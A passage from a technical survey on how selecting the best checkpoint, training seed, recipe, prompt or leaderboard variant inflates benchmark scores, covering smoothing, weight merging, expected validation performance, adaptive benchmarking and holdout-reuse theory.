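The success rate is high partly because the task was easy. The candidates were few and far apart in training, and with enough answers per prompt, the sampling error of a measured improvement was 0.04 points or less. Smith and Winkler's simulation showed that gaps several times larger than the noise are easy to detect. Choosing among 30 checkpoints saved close together near the end of a run would be much harder. All 72 selections also came from the same three runs, so they are far from 72 independent tests of the method.

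### Averaging neighbouring scores

A team can reduce the luck in a peak by averaging each checkpoint's score with those of its neighbours and choosing the highest average. Suppose a run has 30 equally good checkpoints, each with 1.5 points of independent answer noise. The highest single score is on average 3.1 points too high. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints cuts the noise to 0.67 points. The 26 possible groups of five overlap, and only six can be completely separate, so the highest average is inflated by between 0.9 points (the value for six independent groups) and 1.3 points (the value for 26).

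Smoothing doesn't remove question noise that neighbouring checkpoints share, and it can hide real changes. Echevarrieta and colleagues warn that a smoothed curve may make the last policy look best when an earlier one was better. If the 40-step fall in the GRPO run had been a short dip, an average over 100 steps would have hidden most of it. A smoothed average combines the scores of several checkpoints, so the team still has to pick one from the best group and test it.

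Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, used the fluctuation between late checkpoints to judge the benchmarks themselves. Their data cover 30 benchmarks and hundreds of language models with 60 million to 32 billion weights, and include 900,000 benchmark results. For each benchmark they calculate

noise = standard deviation of the last n checkpoints' scores / mean of those scores

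signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, across models trained with similar compute

and divide the signal by the noise. Dividing by the mean makes benchmarks with different scales comparable.

Scores of late checkpoints can differ by more than the gains that papers report. For models with 1 billion weights, scores on ARC-Challenge, a science test, spanned 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints. If the scores are spread evenly around their average, the best of the 30 is about 0.85 points above it.

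Heineman and colleagues trained ten models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders to check whether one run is enough to measure this noise. Benchmarks whose scores differed more between these runs also tended to fluctuate more between late checkpoints of one run. This fluctuation explained 82% of the variation between benchmarks in the noise from starting weights, and 86% in the noise from data order. A team can therefore identify the noisier benchmarks without repeating the training. But this measure, like a training curve, leaves out question noise.

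The signal-to-noise ratio also predicted whether small experiments lead to good decisions. Heineman and colleagues trained models on 25 datasets and checked, for every pair of datasets, whether small models ranked the two in the same order as models with 1 billion weights did. The ratio explained 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how often the orders agreed, while signal or noise alone explained little. A benchmark with steady scores can still be a poor guide if all the models score alike, as they do on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test.

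The researchers also forecast the scores of a 13-billion-weight model from those of smaller models. Forecast errors tended to be larger on benchmarks where the scores of the large model's last 30 checkpoints fluctuated more, and this noise explained 43% of the variation in error. Averaging scores over several checkpoints consistently improved predictions from small models to large ones. For some benchmarks, using only a less noisy subset of the questions also improved predictions, even when the subset contained fewer than half of the questions.

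### Merging neighbouring weights

Merging averages the weights of several checkpoints to make a new model, instead of averaging their scores. *MaP*, a method published in October 2025, takes this approach. With m checkpoints whose weights are w₁ to w_m, the merged weights are

w̄ = (w₁ + w₂ + ... + w_m) / m

Each training step uses a small sample of the data, so it moves the weights partly in a random direction. Late in training, the checkpoints may scatter around a common centre. If their deviations from it were independent, averaging the weights of m checkpoints would divide the variance of the deviation by m. Neighbouring checkpoints aren't independent, so the actual reduction is smaller.

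Jensen's inequality, which explained why the highest score is biased, also explains why merging can help. If the training loss L, the error that training tries to reduce, is convex in the region that contains the checkpoints, then

L(w̄) ≤ ( L(w₁) + L(w₂) + ... + L(w_m) ) / m

The merged model's loss is then no higher than the average loss of the checkpoints in it. The condition is plausible for checkpoints close together late in one run, but it can fail for checkpoints far apart or from different runs. A lower loss doesn't guarantee a higher benchmark score.

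Unlike smoothing, merging produces a model that the team can test and release. It reduces the random differences between checkpoints, but the merged model's score still contains answer and question noise. Selection doesn't inflate that score if the team decides in advance which checkpoints to merge, but it does if the team tries ten merges and reports the best one.

### Confirming the choice

Several of these studies used separate data to choose a checkpoint and to measure its final performance. Zhang and colleagues used separate prompts for the two steps. For their question-answering experiment, Chen and colleagues split 700 questions evenly between choosing the checkpoint and reporting its final score, and trained on none of them.

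On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, Chen and colleagues used a procedure that took less compute. Starting from a model already trained with GiGPO, they continued training with their own method under various settings and tested each candidate checkpoint twice. They tested the best few up to 12 times, made their final choice, and then tested only the chosen checkpoint and the starting model with 12 new evaluation seeds. The smaller model improved on its starting point by 1.7 points in the selection tests and 1.5 in the new ones. The larger model improved by 4.3 and 4.2 points, respectively.

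The smaller model's raw score rose from 82.1% to 83.1% in the new tests. The starting model's score also rose, from 80.4% to 81.5%, so the new evaluation seeds were probably a little easier for both. The smaller model's rise therefore doesn't show that its selection score was free of luck.

New evaluation seeds remove the luck in the sampled answers, but both rounds used the same 256 shopping tasks. If the chosen checkpoint happened to suit those tasks, it would have had the same advantage in the second round. That advantage is probably small, because checkpoints from one run share most of the noise that comes from the choice of tasks.

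## Choosing the best seed, recipe or private variant

A team that compares whole training runs may keep only the winning recipe and use it to train a new model. The new model lacks any ability the winner gained from a lucky training seed, so the score usually drops more than it does when a team picks a checkpoint from one run and keeps the weights it tested.

### What the winner keeps

The score of run j of recipe i has three parts:

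score_ij = a_i + t_ij + d_ij

Here a_i is the recipe's average true ability over many training seeds. The training noise t_ij is this run's true ability minus that average, and d_ij is the evaluation noise, from answers and questions, that differs between candidates.

Suppose a team trains ten recipes once each, and the standard deviations are 1 point for recipe effects, 2 for training noise and 2 for evaluation noise. The variances sum to 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, so the scores have a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 × 3 = 4.6 points above the mean.

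As in the reliability formula, each source contributes to this lead in proportion to its variance. One ninth of the lead (0.5 points) comes from the recipe, four ninths (2.05 points) from training noise and four ninths from evaluation noise. The true performance of the winning weights is therefore 2.6 points better than average, but a new run of the same recipe will on average be only 0.5 points better. A team that expects the new run to match the winning score will be 4.1 points too optimistic.

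| What the team compares | Winner's observed lead (points) | Real lead of its weights | Real lead of a new run of its recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten recipes, one run each | 4.6 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| The same, with evaluation noise halved | 3.8 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Ten training seeds of one recipe | 4.4 | 2.2 | 0 |

More testing helps in choosing weights but hardly helps in choosing a recipe, because it doesn't reduce training noise. Training each recipe three times and comparing the averages raises the chosen recipe's real lead from 0.5 to 0.8 points. Using the same 30 runs to train 30 equally varied recipes once each would raise it to 0.7, but the observed lead would be 6.1 points, which is much more misleading.

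### Are lucky training seeds really better?

How much better the best seed's weights really are depends on how much seeds change true ability. Jordan (2023) measured this in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* by training a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and changing only the training seed. After 64 passes through the training data, accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points.

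Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that scored highest on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points. The best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

These networks always give the same answer to the same image, so the luck was all question noise. Each run happened to get a slightly different set of images right. Jordan's formula removes it:

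variance of true ability = n/(n − 1) × ( variance of the scores − (1/n²) × sum of the variances of the marks on each question )

If the runs' errors on different questions are independent, the two terms in the bracket are equal and the result is zero. A truly better run tends to do better throughout the test, so marks on different questions are correlated across runs, which adds variance to the scores. For the fully trained networks, independent errors would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points, very close to the 0.149 observed. The difference in variance corresponds to a true standard deviation of 0.033 points.

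Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an early language model from Google, 1,000 times each on the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples.)

| Training | Observed standard deviation (points) | True standard deviation (points) | Share of the variance that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 | 86% |
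| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.149 | 0.033 | 5% |
| BERT-base | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% |
| BERT-large | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% |

The best of 100 fully trained CIFAR-10 networks would lead the average by about 0.37 points, of which only 0.02 would be real. With BERT-large, most of the lead would be real, because its fine-tuning was unstable and some runs were much worse than others. True differences were also larger when the test images were unlike the training images. For networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the true standard deviation was 0.034 points on the standard test and 0.257 on sketches. Language models are often given tasks unlike most of their training text, so the near-zero true differences on standard image tests may not apply to them.

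In an earlier experiment, reported in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) also used BERT-large. They fine-tuned it 2,100 times on four tasks, varying only the order of the training data and the starting weights of the final layer. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the best of 625 runs scored 77.3%, about 7 points above published results for the same model. Selecting the best run inflated that score, because they used the same 277 questions to choose the run and to score it. But many runs on the smaller datasets failed to learn and did little better than always giving the most common answer, so some of the variation between runs was certainly real. In such cases, training several times mainly protects against a failed run.

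Dodge and colleagues concluded that some training seeds are consistently better than others. Their statistical evidence is weaker than it looks, because they picked the best and worst seeds and then tested the difference on the same data. Even if seeds had no effect, comparing the best and worst of 25 this way would typically give a p-value of about 0.005. Five of the eight p-values they report are between 0.003 and 0.033, roughly what this selection would produce, and the other three are much smaller.

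They also found that one set of starting weights came first on two tasks, second on another and third on the fourth. If starting weights made no difference, the chance of any set finishing in the top three on all four tasks would be about 1 in 200. But a good seed number is unlikely to carry over to other models, because it produces the same starting weights only in the same program and model. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compared five training seeds across two collections of language tasks and found none that was best everywhere, and no support for the popular belief that seed 42 is lucky.

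*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used separate test data to measure the benefit of choosing a seed. Its probes are small classifiers that read the internal state of Google's Gemini model. Choosing the seed with the lowest validation error instead of a typical seed reduced test error by a median of 0.003. Switching from a simple probe design to the best one reduced test error by 0.039, from 0.064 to 0.025.

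### Three training seeds, 7.7 points apart

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. They spent several weeks comparing training data and methods before checking how much the training seed mattered. Three runs of one recipe, tested without random sampling on 1,000 questions, scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or recipe, and it overturned five conclusions they had already recorded.

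One of those changes was selecting training examples by the structure of their reasoning. The selected examples gave a score of 69.5%, compared with 69.0% for the same number of examples drawn at random. Only one accuracy effect held up, a 6.9-point difference replicated across 15 separately trained models.

The low-scoring run really did produce a worse model. The sampling error of a 1,000-question test, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos put at ±3.4 points, is too small to explain its gap to the others. It also failed to give its answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. Releasing either of the better models would avoid a real loss. But a team that adopted the recipe because of the 76.4% score should expect the next run to score about 73.8%, the average of the three, with some risk of another failure.

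Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, each recipe needs about 11 runs for a 90% chance of detecting their largest single effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 runs for a 3.2-point effect. These numbers are rough because the standard deviation was estimated from only three runs, and its 95% confidence interval extends from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Other properties varied much less than accuracy, and all three models almost always reasoned in Greek.

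### Training seeds in reinforcement learning

Most of the recent measurements from reinforcement learning show less variation than this, at least in averages over several benchmarks. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained two maths models with three training seeds each, using the standard algorithm GRPO. Averaged over six benchmarks with 32 answers per question, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.46 points for the model with 1.5 billion weights and 0.44 for the one with 7 billion.

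Scores on single benchmarks vary more than averages across benchmarks. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) reports standard deviations between GRPO runs of 0.4 points on MATH500 and 1.4 on AIME 2024. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), three training runs of a 4-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.20 points on the benchmark average and 5.10 on AIME. The 5.10 points may not reflect any difference in ability, because a single pass through 30 problems has 6 to 7 points of answer noise in models of similar quality.

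Larger models' scores may vary less from run to run. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found standard deviations below 0.5 points for a programming model with 32 billion weights and about 0.7 to 1.0 for one with 7 billion. But a 35-billion-weight agent in *MLToolBench* (2026) scored 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% on machine-learning tasks, a standard deviation of 1.0 points. The researchers tested the final checkpoint of every run, so they could not pick a lucky one. Their new method led the older one by 20.8 points, far too much for seed luck to explain, and its worst run beat the older method's best.

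In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, average scores also vary less between runs than scores on single tests. Three pretraining runs in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% over a set of tasks. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences on individual benchmarks between eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights, even when the order of the data was the same.

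Nearly all these studies used only three training seeds, which can easily miss an occasional failure. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a study of models that operate a computer screen, the results fell into two clusters, but the second became visible only with the tenth seed. The study also tested every combination of three separate batches of training data and eight training seeds. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance, and repeated tests of the same checkpoint gave identical results. Most of the variance came from the batch of data and from differences between runs that neither the batch nor the seed explained.

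Studies also use the word "seed" to mean different things. In *WinDOM* (2026), the training seed controlled which 8,000 prompts the model trained on, their order and the sampling of its attempts, yet three runs differed by at most 0.9 points. A team that repeats a run with new seeds but the same data may miss much of the training noise.

### Recipes judged by one run

Small differences between recipes often disappear when researchers repeat the training with different seeds. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a modified version, Cue-GRPO, on AIME problems. With the main experiment's training seed, Cue-GRPO solved 8.6% of problems on a single try and GRPO solved 7.6%. With the other two seeds, Cue-GRPO scored lower than GRPO, 8.3% against 8.4% and 8.2% against 8.7%, so its average lead across the three seeds was only 0.1 points. Its lead in solving a problem at least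 once in 256 tries was more consistent, at 2.3 to 4.4 points with all three seeds.

In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a change to the recipe improved a measure of logical consistency by 1.1 points with one training seed and 0.5 with another. Changing the seed while keeping the recipe fixed moved the score by 1.3 to 2.8 points. The main text shows the results for the better seed, and the appendix states that two seeds don't establish a consistent gain.

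A search for better prompts has the same problem, although it leaves the model's weights unchanged. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) examines an extra step in GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps promising versions. On some tasks, the step seemed to lower scores substantially. When the researchers repeated several of those searches with new random choices, the scores were within a few points of those without the step. On the noisier tasks, scores from repeated searches by the standard method had a standard deviation of 3 to 5 points.

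*Tulu 3* (2024) lists the average benchmark scores of 14 mixtures of training data, which range from 60.54% to 62.27%. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.49 points, and the best mixture leads the second by 0.28. If training seeds changed this average by about 0.45 points, as in the GRPO runs above, they could produce nearly all the spread, and a new run of the winning mixture would probably score close to the mean of the 14. At another stage, the developers trained several seeds and released the best run itself, which preserved any real advantage in its weights.

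One remedy is to measure training noise first and judge differences against it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports three runs of its main recipe, ScaleRL. The researchers fitted a curve to each run to estimate the pass rate it would eventually reach, and the three estimates gave a margin of about ±2 points. When they removed the recipe's components one at a time, most versions reached a similar final level, so they compared how efficiently each version got there.

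Training two recipes with the same seeds can cancel some of the noise in their comparison, but not reliably. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, a new method's lead over GRPO on the smaller model was 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points with the three shared seeds, which is much less variation than the spread in each method's scores would imply. But for Cue-GRPO, the differences with shared seeds varied at least as much as differences between independent runs would.

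### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, run by the organisation LMArena, ranks models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model, named after Bradley and Terry, converts the votes into ratings:

probability that model i beats model j = 1 / ( 1 + exp(β_j − β_i) )

where β_i and β_j are the models' strengths, which the Arena rescales to numbers around 1,000. A lead of 100 points on this scale corresponds to winning about 64% of votes.

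*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many unnamed variants on the Arena before releasing a model. The researchers asked anonymous models who had made them, and identified 27 private variants from Meta in the weeks before its Llama 4 release, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10 and Amazon 7. A company could publish its favourite variant and withhold the other scores. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the Arena.

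To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues simulated variants with an average rating of 1,200 and took the highest rating. The paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in its summary of findings but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. If ratings are normally distributed, their standard deviation would have to be 65 points to produce the first gain but only 27 to produce the second.

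LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. The variants in the simulation also differ in real strength, so part of the gain would come from finding a better model. A company keeps that part if it releases the winning variant, but Singh and colleagues note that nothing guaranteed that the public version was the one on the leaderboard. A company that releases different weights may lose that part of the gain.

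The researchers also tested real models. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The 95% confidence intervals were about ±21 points, so the gap is 1.1 times its standard error and consistent with chance. Two variants of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap is 2.2 times its standard error, so it probably includes some real difference.

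LMArena estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each inflates the best rating by about 11 points. A simple calculation gives a similar result. If a model wins half of its 3,000 votes against opponents with known ratings, its rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest-rated of 50 equally good variants would be rated about 14 points too high. For 27 variants, the inflation would be about 13 points, or 21 if the confidence intervals were as wide as those for the identical copies. These estimates are all much less than 100 points, but the identical copies ranked several places apart with a difference of only 17 points.

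LMArena also replied that the inflation fades as new votes arrive. This is correct if the new votes are for the same weights, but the old votes still count. If a model had 2,000 votes before selection and received 2,000 more afterwards, half of the inflation would remain. For companies that had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena said it would mark the model's rating as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

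In an earlier response, the operators stressed that they publish only the score of the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that this doesn't address cherry-picking. If the company uses the private scores to choose which model to release, the published score is still the highest of many.

### Reporting the best score for a given number of tries

Singh and colleagues recommended publishing the scores of all private variants. With all the scores, readers can estimate how high the best one would have been with fewer tries, using a method called expected validation performance. Dodge and colleagues introduced the method in *Show Your Work* (2019) so that a recipe tuned with 100 runs could be compared with one tuned with five as if both had been given five.

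Sort the scores of N runs from lowest to highest, v₁ to v_N. The estimated average of the best score among x runs is

expected best of x = sum over i of v_i × [ (i/N)^x − ((i − 1)/N)^x ]

The bracket is the probability that v_i is the highest of x scores drawn at random from the N. A plot of the result against x shows how much of a high score might come from the number of tries. Unlike the factor g(K), the method doesn't assume a normal distribution.

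The formula allows the same run to be drawn more than once, so x draws often contain fewer than x different runs, and the estimate tends to be too low. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved this bias and found that the confidence intervals usually calculated with the formula are also poor. They derived an unbiased alternative that draws each run at most once. Its weight for v_i is C(i − 1, x − 1)/C(N, x), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Applied to Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three runs, the two formulas give:

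| Runs (x) | Original formula | Unbiased formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| 2 | 75.5% | 76.3% |
| 3 | 76.1% | 76.4% |

The best of the three runs scored 76.4%, but the original formula gives an expected best of three of 76.1%. The unbiased formula can't extrapolate beyond the N runs available.

Both formulas estimate the best observed score, including its inflation. In Dodge and colleagues' experiments with BERT, the expected best score was still rising after hundreds of runs, and it rose further when they tested each run more often. Some of that increase came from finding better models, but noise would make the expected best score rise even if every run were equally good.

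## What happens when the same benchmark guides many choices in a row

Model development rarely stops after one choice. The team makes further changes to the winner of one comparison and tests them on the same questions. Over many rounds, the benchmark works like the reward in reinforcement learning, because the team keeps high-scoring versions and builds the next ones from them. This happens even if no question ever enters the training data. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls this adaptive benchmarking.

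### How luck carries over

Suppose a model scores 5 points higher than the version it replaces, but only 2 of those points are real improvement and the other 3 are luck. The next round starts from this model. Retesting it on the same questions removes any luck in the sampled answers, but not the luck from which questions the benchmark includes. A successor that answers most questions the same way inherits most of that luck.

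Luck can build up over successive rounds when each version inherits some of it from its parent. Suppose every version has a true ability of 50%, whatever the team changes. In each round, the team makes four variants of the current version and moves to the one that scores highest on 500 questions. Each variant answers a random tenth of the questions afresh, with an even chance of being right, and keeps its parent's answers to the rest. It inherits about nine tenths of its parent's luck, and choosing the best of four adds about 1 point. On average, the chosen version's score is 1.0 points too high after one round, 6.5 after ten and 8.8 after 20. Those 20 rounds test 80 variants in total. If the team had tested 80 unrelated versions in a single round, the best score would have been only 5.4 points too high on average.

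### Language models that rewrote their own instructions

Hu and Tang measured the effect in loops where a language model improves its own instructions. For their main study, they fixed the design and hypotheses in writing before the first run. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion weights and three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request (Banking77), and school maths problems (GSM8K).

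Each run started from a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the model saw its current instruction and four questions it had got wrong, and wrote four new versions. The best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on the selection set, which had 16, 64 or 256 questions and stayed the same throughout the run. The four questions came from outside the selection set, so the set's size affected only which instruction was chosen. Another 600 questions measured the real accuracy.

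The table shows averages over eight runs, in points. The real gain is the improvement on the 600 held-out questions, and the excess is the final selection score minus the held-out accuracy.

| Model and task | Real gain: 16 questions | 64 | 256 | Excess: 16 questions | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
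| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77, the selection score rose by 12.5 points with 16 questions while the real accuracy fell slightly. Using more questions clearly improved the result on TREC, but not on the other two tasks.

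Some of the excess was present from the start, because the first instruction could also score high on the selection set by luck. Excluding that initial excess, the inflation with 16 questions averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10 and 13.6 in rounds 11 to 20. In those last rounds, it averaged 7.2 points with 64 questions and 1.7 with 256. Going from 16 to 64 questions roughly halved the inflation, and going from 64 to 256 cut it to about a quarter of what remained. That fits the formula for unequal candidates, in which the inflation falls faster once real differences outweigh the noise.

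Each run tested about 80 candidates. If 80 candidates were equally good and unrelated, the best score among them on 16 questions could be 30 points too high, about twice the error Hu and Tang found. But their rewrites resembled one another, and most were worse than the instruction they were meant to replace. In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on the held-out questions. On TREC, 75% to 100% of the first rewrites improved the score. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points.

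The loops also accepted many harmful changes. In the main study, 28% of accepted rewrites lowered held-out accuracy when the loop used 16 selection questions, and 33% did when it used 256. Many of these losses were too small to distinguish from measurement error. The share that lowered accuracy by at least 1.8 points fell from 19% with 16 questions to 11% with 256.

Requiring a margin before accepting a change didn't help over whole runs, although in theory it should when most changes do harm. With 16 questions, runs that used a threshold calibrated on pilot runs ended 2.1 points below runs that kept whatever scored better (standard error 1.1). Runs that chose on half of the questions and confirmed on the other half ended 1.6 points below (standard error 1.2). Using a standard significance test lost 7.4 points on TREC for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger one, because the test accepted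 only three rewrites in 16 runs.

The inflation also occurred with competent starting instructions and in a different search loop. When Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model, started from a competent instruction, its first four runs with 16 questions reported average gains of 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77. The real changes were −2.2 and 0.0. GEPA, the prompt-rewriting program, reported a gain of 38.8 points on its 16 validation questions for TREC, but the real gain was 19.2. With a larger search budget, GEPA's real gain on TREC was about the same with 16, 64 and 256 questions (18.5, 20.4 and 19.0 points). Using 16 questions gave a much worse estimate of the gain than using 256, but left enough budget to try about ten times as many programs.

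### What applies to checkpoints

Hu and Tang's candidates were prompts, not checkpoints, and the models' weights never changed. But for any kind of candidate, when a team reuses a selection set, the measured gain minus the real gain equals the change in inflation. Larger selection sets should also reduce inflation for checkpoints, though the sizes in the table don't apply to them.

Training normally improves a model on average, at least for a while, whereas most of these rewrites did harm, so a larger share of a checkpoint's measured gain may be real. A selection loop begins when a team goes back to the highest-scoring checkpoint and trains from there, or builds its next recipe on the winning one. Successive checkpoints in one run don't form such a loop, because training continues from the latest weights whatever the scores are.

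Hu and Tang's models always picked the most likely token, and the loop stored each score, so an instruction that scored well by luck kept its full advantage. Scores are noisier when checkpoints sample their answers, but a team can remove most of the luck that would carry into later rounds by testing each winner again. If the candidates are as similar as Wang's two SWE-bench runs, choosing the best of four and retesting it would add only a few tenths of a point of lasting luck per round.

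### Lock-in

A lucky score also makes it harder for later candidates to be accepted. Late in Hu and Tang's runs with 16 questions, the current instruction's score was about 13.6 points too high. A rewrite that was really 5 points better but inherited none of this luck would score 8.6 points lower on average, so the loop would usually reject it. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. If the rewrite inherited all the luck, it would score 5 points higher.

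Their evidence is a comparison with a model that assumes fresh questions for every decision. The model fits well on average for rewrites accepted in the first round. With 16 questions, the measured gains for these rewrites were 9.1 points too high, and the model gives 9.0. For rewrites that replaced an instruction already selected on the same questions, the measured gains were only 5.2 points too high, against 9.7 in the model. For these later rewrites, the measured gains were 1.9 points too high with 64 questions, against 3.7 in the model, and 0.5 points too high with 256, against 1.1. Lock-in would produce this pattern, because the old instruction's luck is subtracted from every measured gain. Hu and Tang made the comparison after seeing the data, and it doesn't isolate the cause.

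It is still unclear whether lock-in makes the loops miss real improvements. In the runs that scored every rewrite, the share that beat the current instruction on the selection set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. On the held-out questions, the share fell only to 16%, which suggests that the loops missed some good rewrites. But most of these apparent improvements were below 1.8 points, about the standard error of the held-out comparison, and only 2.3% of the late rewrites were better by more than that. Hu and Tang also drew new selection questions every round, which should prevent lock-in. This didn't raise the final gain, though they tried it in only one setting with three runs.

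### When an inflated score prevents a false upgrade

The same subtraction can protect a team from replacing a good model with a worse one. In *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, Chen and Li (2026) consider a team that picks the best of several models, trains it further and then checks whether the new version is better. They prove that, under certain conditions, the team can compare the two versions on the selection questions, rather than on fresh ones as usually advised, and still control the risk of a false upgrade.

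Their test counts only the questions on which the two versions differ. Let b be the number that only the new version gets right, and c the number that only the old version gets right. The test calculates the probability that b + c fair coin tosses would give at least b heads, and accepts the upgrade if this is at most 5%. With ten differences, nine in favour of the new version are enough (1.1%), but eight are not (5.5%).

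Selection makes the test stricter. The old version won partly because it was lucky on some questions, and the new version can only tie or do worse on questions the old version got right. If the new version isn't really better, the chance of accepting it therefore stays at or below 5%, however strongly the candidates' answers are correlated.

The proof assumes that questions are drawn independently, answers are marked right or wrong, and the parent is chosen for the highest score, with a fixed rule for ties. The team must also fix the data, settings and training seed for each possible successor before anyone sees the selection scores. The guarantee can fail if the team uses the same questions to choose among several successors, as Hu and Tang's loops did. The guarantee also covers only one upgrade, so errors can still accumulate over several upgrades.

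In their main experiments, which covered Banking77 and a task on word forms, Chen and Li chose among three models using 256 questions. Across these and earlier experiments, the winner's score was on average 1.3 to 3.3 points too high. Its successor's score on the same questions retained only part of this excess, so reusing them understated the real gain by 1.1 to 1.8 points. On Banking77, the test accepted 22 of the 24 updates designed to help and none of the 24 designed to do harm.

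Reusing questions also saves computation, because the team already has the old version's answers. With 256 new answers, the team can make 256 comparisons on reused questions but only 128 on fresh ones. In the main experiments, the two methods still led to practically the same accuracy. In 112 earlier comparisons, where every update improved the measured accuracy, the test with reused questions accepted 88% of updates and the test with fresh questions accepted 77%.

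Without the statistical test, the subtraction does not protect enough against approving useless updates. Chen and Li estimate that a team that accepted every measured improvement would approve an update with no real benefit about 33% to 50% of the time.

### Test reuse in theory

If a team fixes all K candidates before testing them on n questions, the largest error in their scores grows roughly as √(ln K / n). If later candidates can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow as fast as √(K/n). *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that reaches this faster rate. The attacker submits many sets of random guesses, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. With 500 yes/no questions and 500 random submissions, the vote would score about 71%, although its true accuracy is 50%. The best single submission would score about 57%.

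Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the best previous one by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. With a margin of 2 points, the published score can improve at most about 50 times, however many models people submit, so most submissions reveal very little about the questions. For K submissions and n questions, the worst-case error of the best published score is on the order of (ln(Kn)/n)^(1/3), which rises very slowly with K.

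The Ladder also suggests why ordinary reuse may do little harm. Developers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect applying the same rule. Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder on 1,785 submissions to a competition for predicting photo quality, with the margin set to one standard error of the paired difference. The resulting ranking hardly differed from the original leaderboard, which already showed little sign of overfitting.

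### Ten years of image benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for two heavily reused benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, in the same way as the originals. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and newer models lost less than older ones. If years of reuse had caused the drop, the newer models should have lost more. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder.

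This argument rules out a large effect that grew over time, but it is less informative about inflation of similar size in every model, which would also leave the ranking unchanged. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models for *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* and found that kind of inflation. They tried 30 random settings for each type of model and compared choosing the best on the test set with choosing it on separate validation data. Choosing on the test set raised scores by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a much smaller language test, but never changed which type of model came first. Their search did not use earlier results to choose later settings, so it doesn't measure how much inflation repeated rounds would add.

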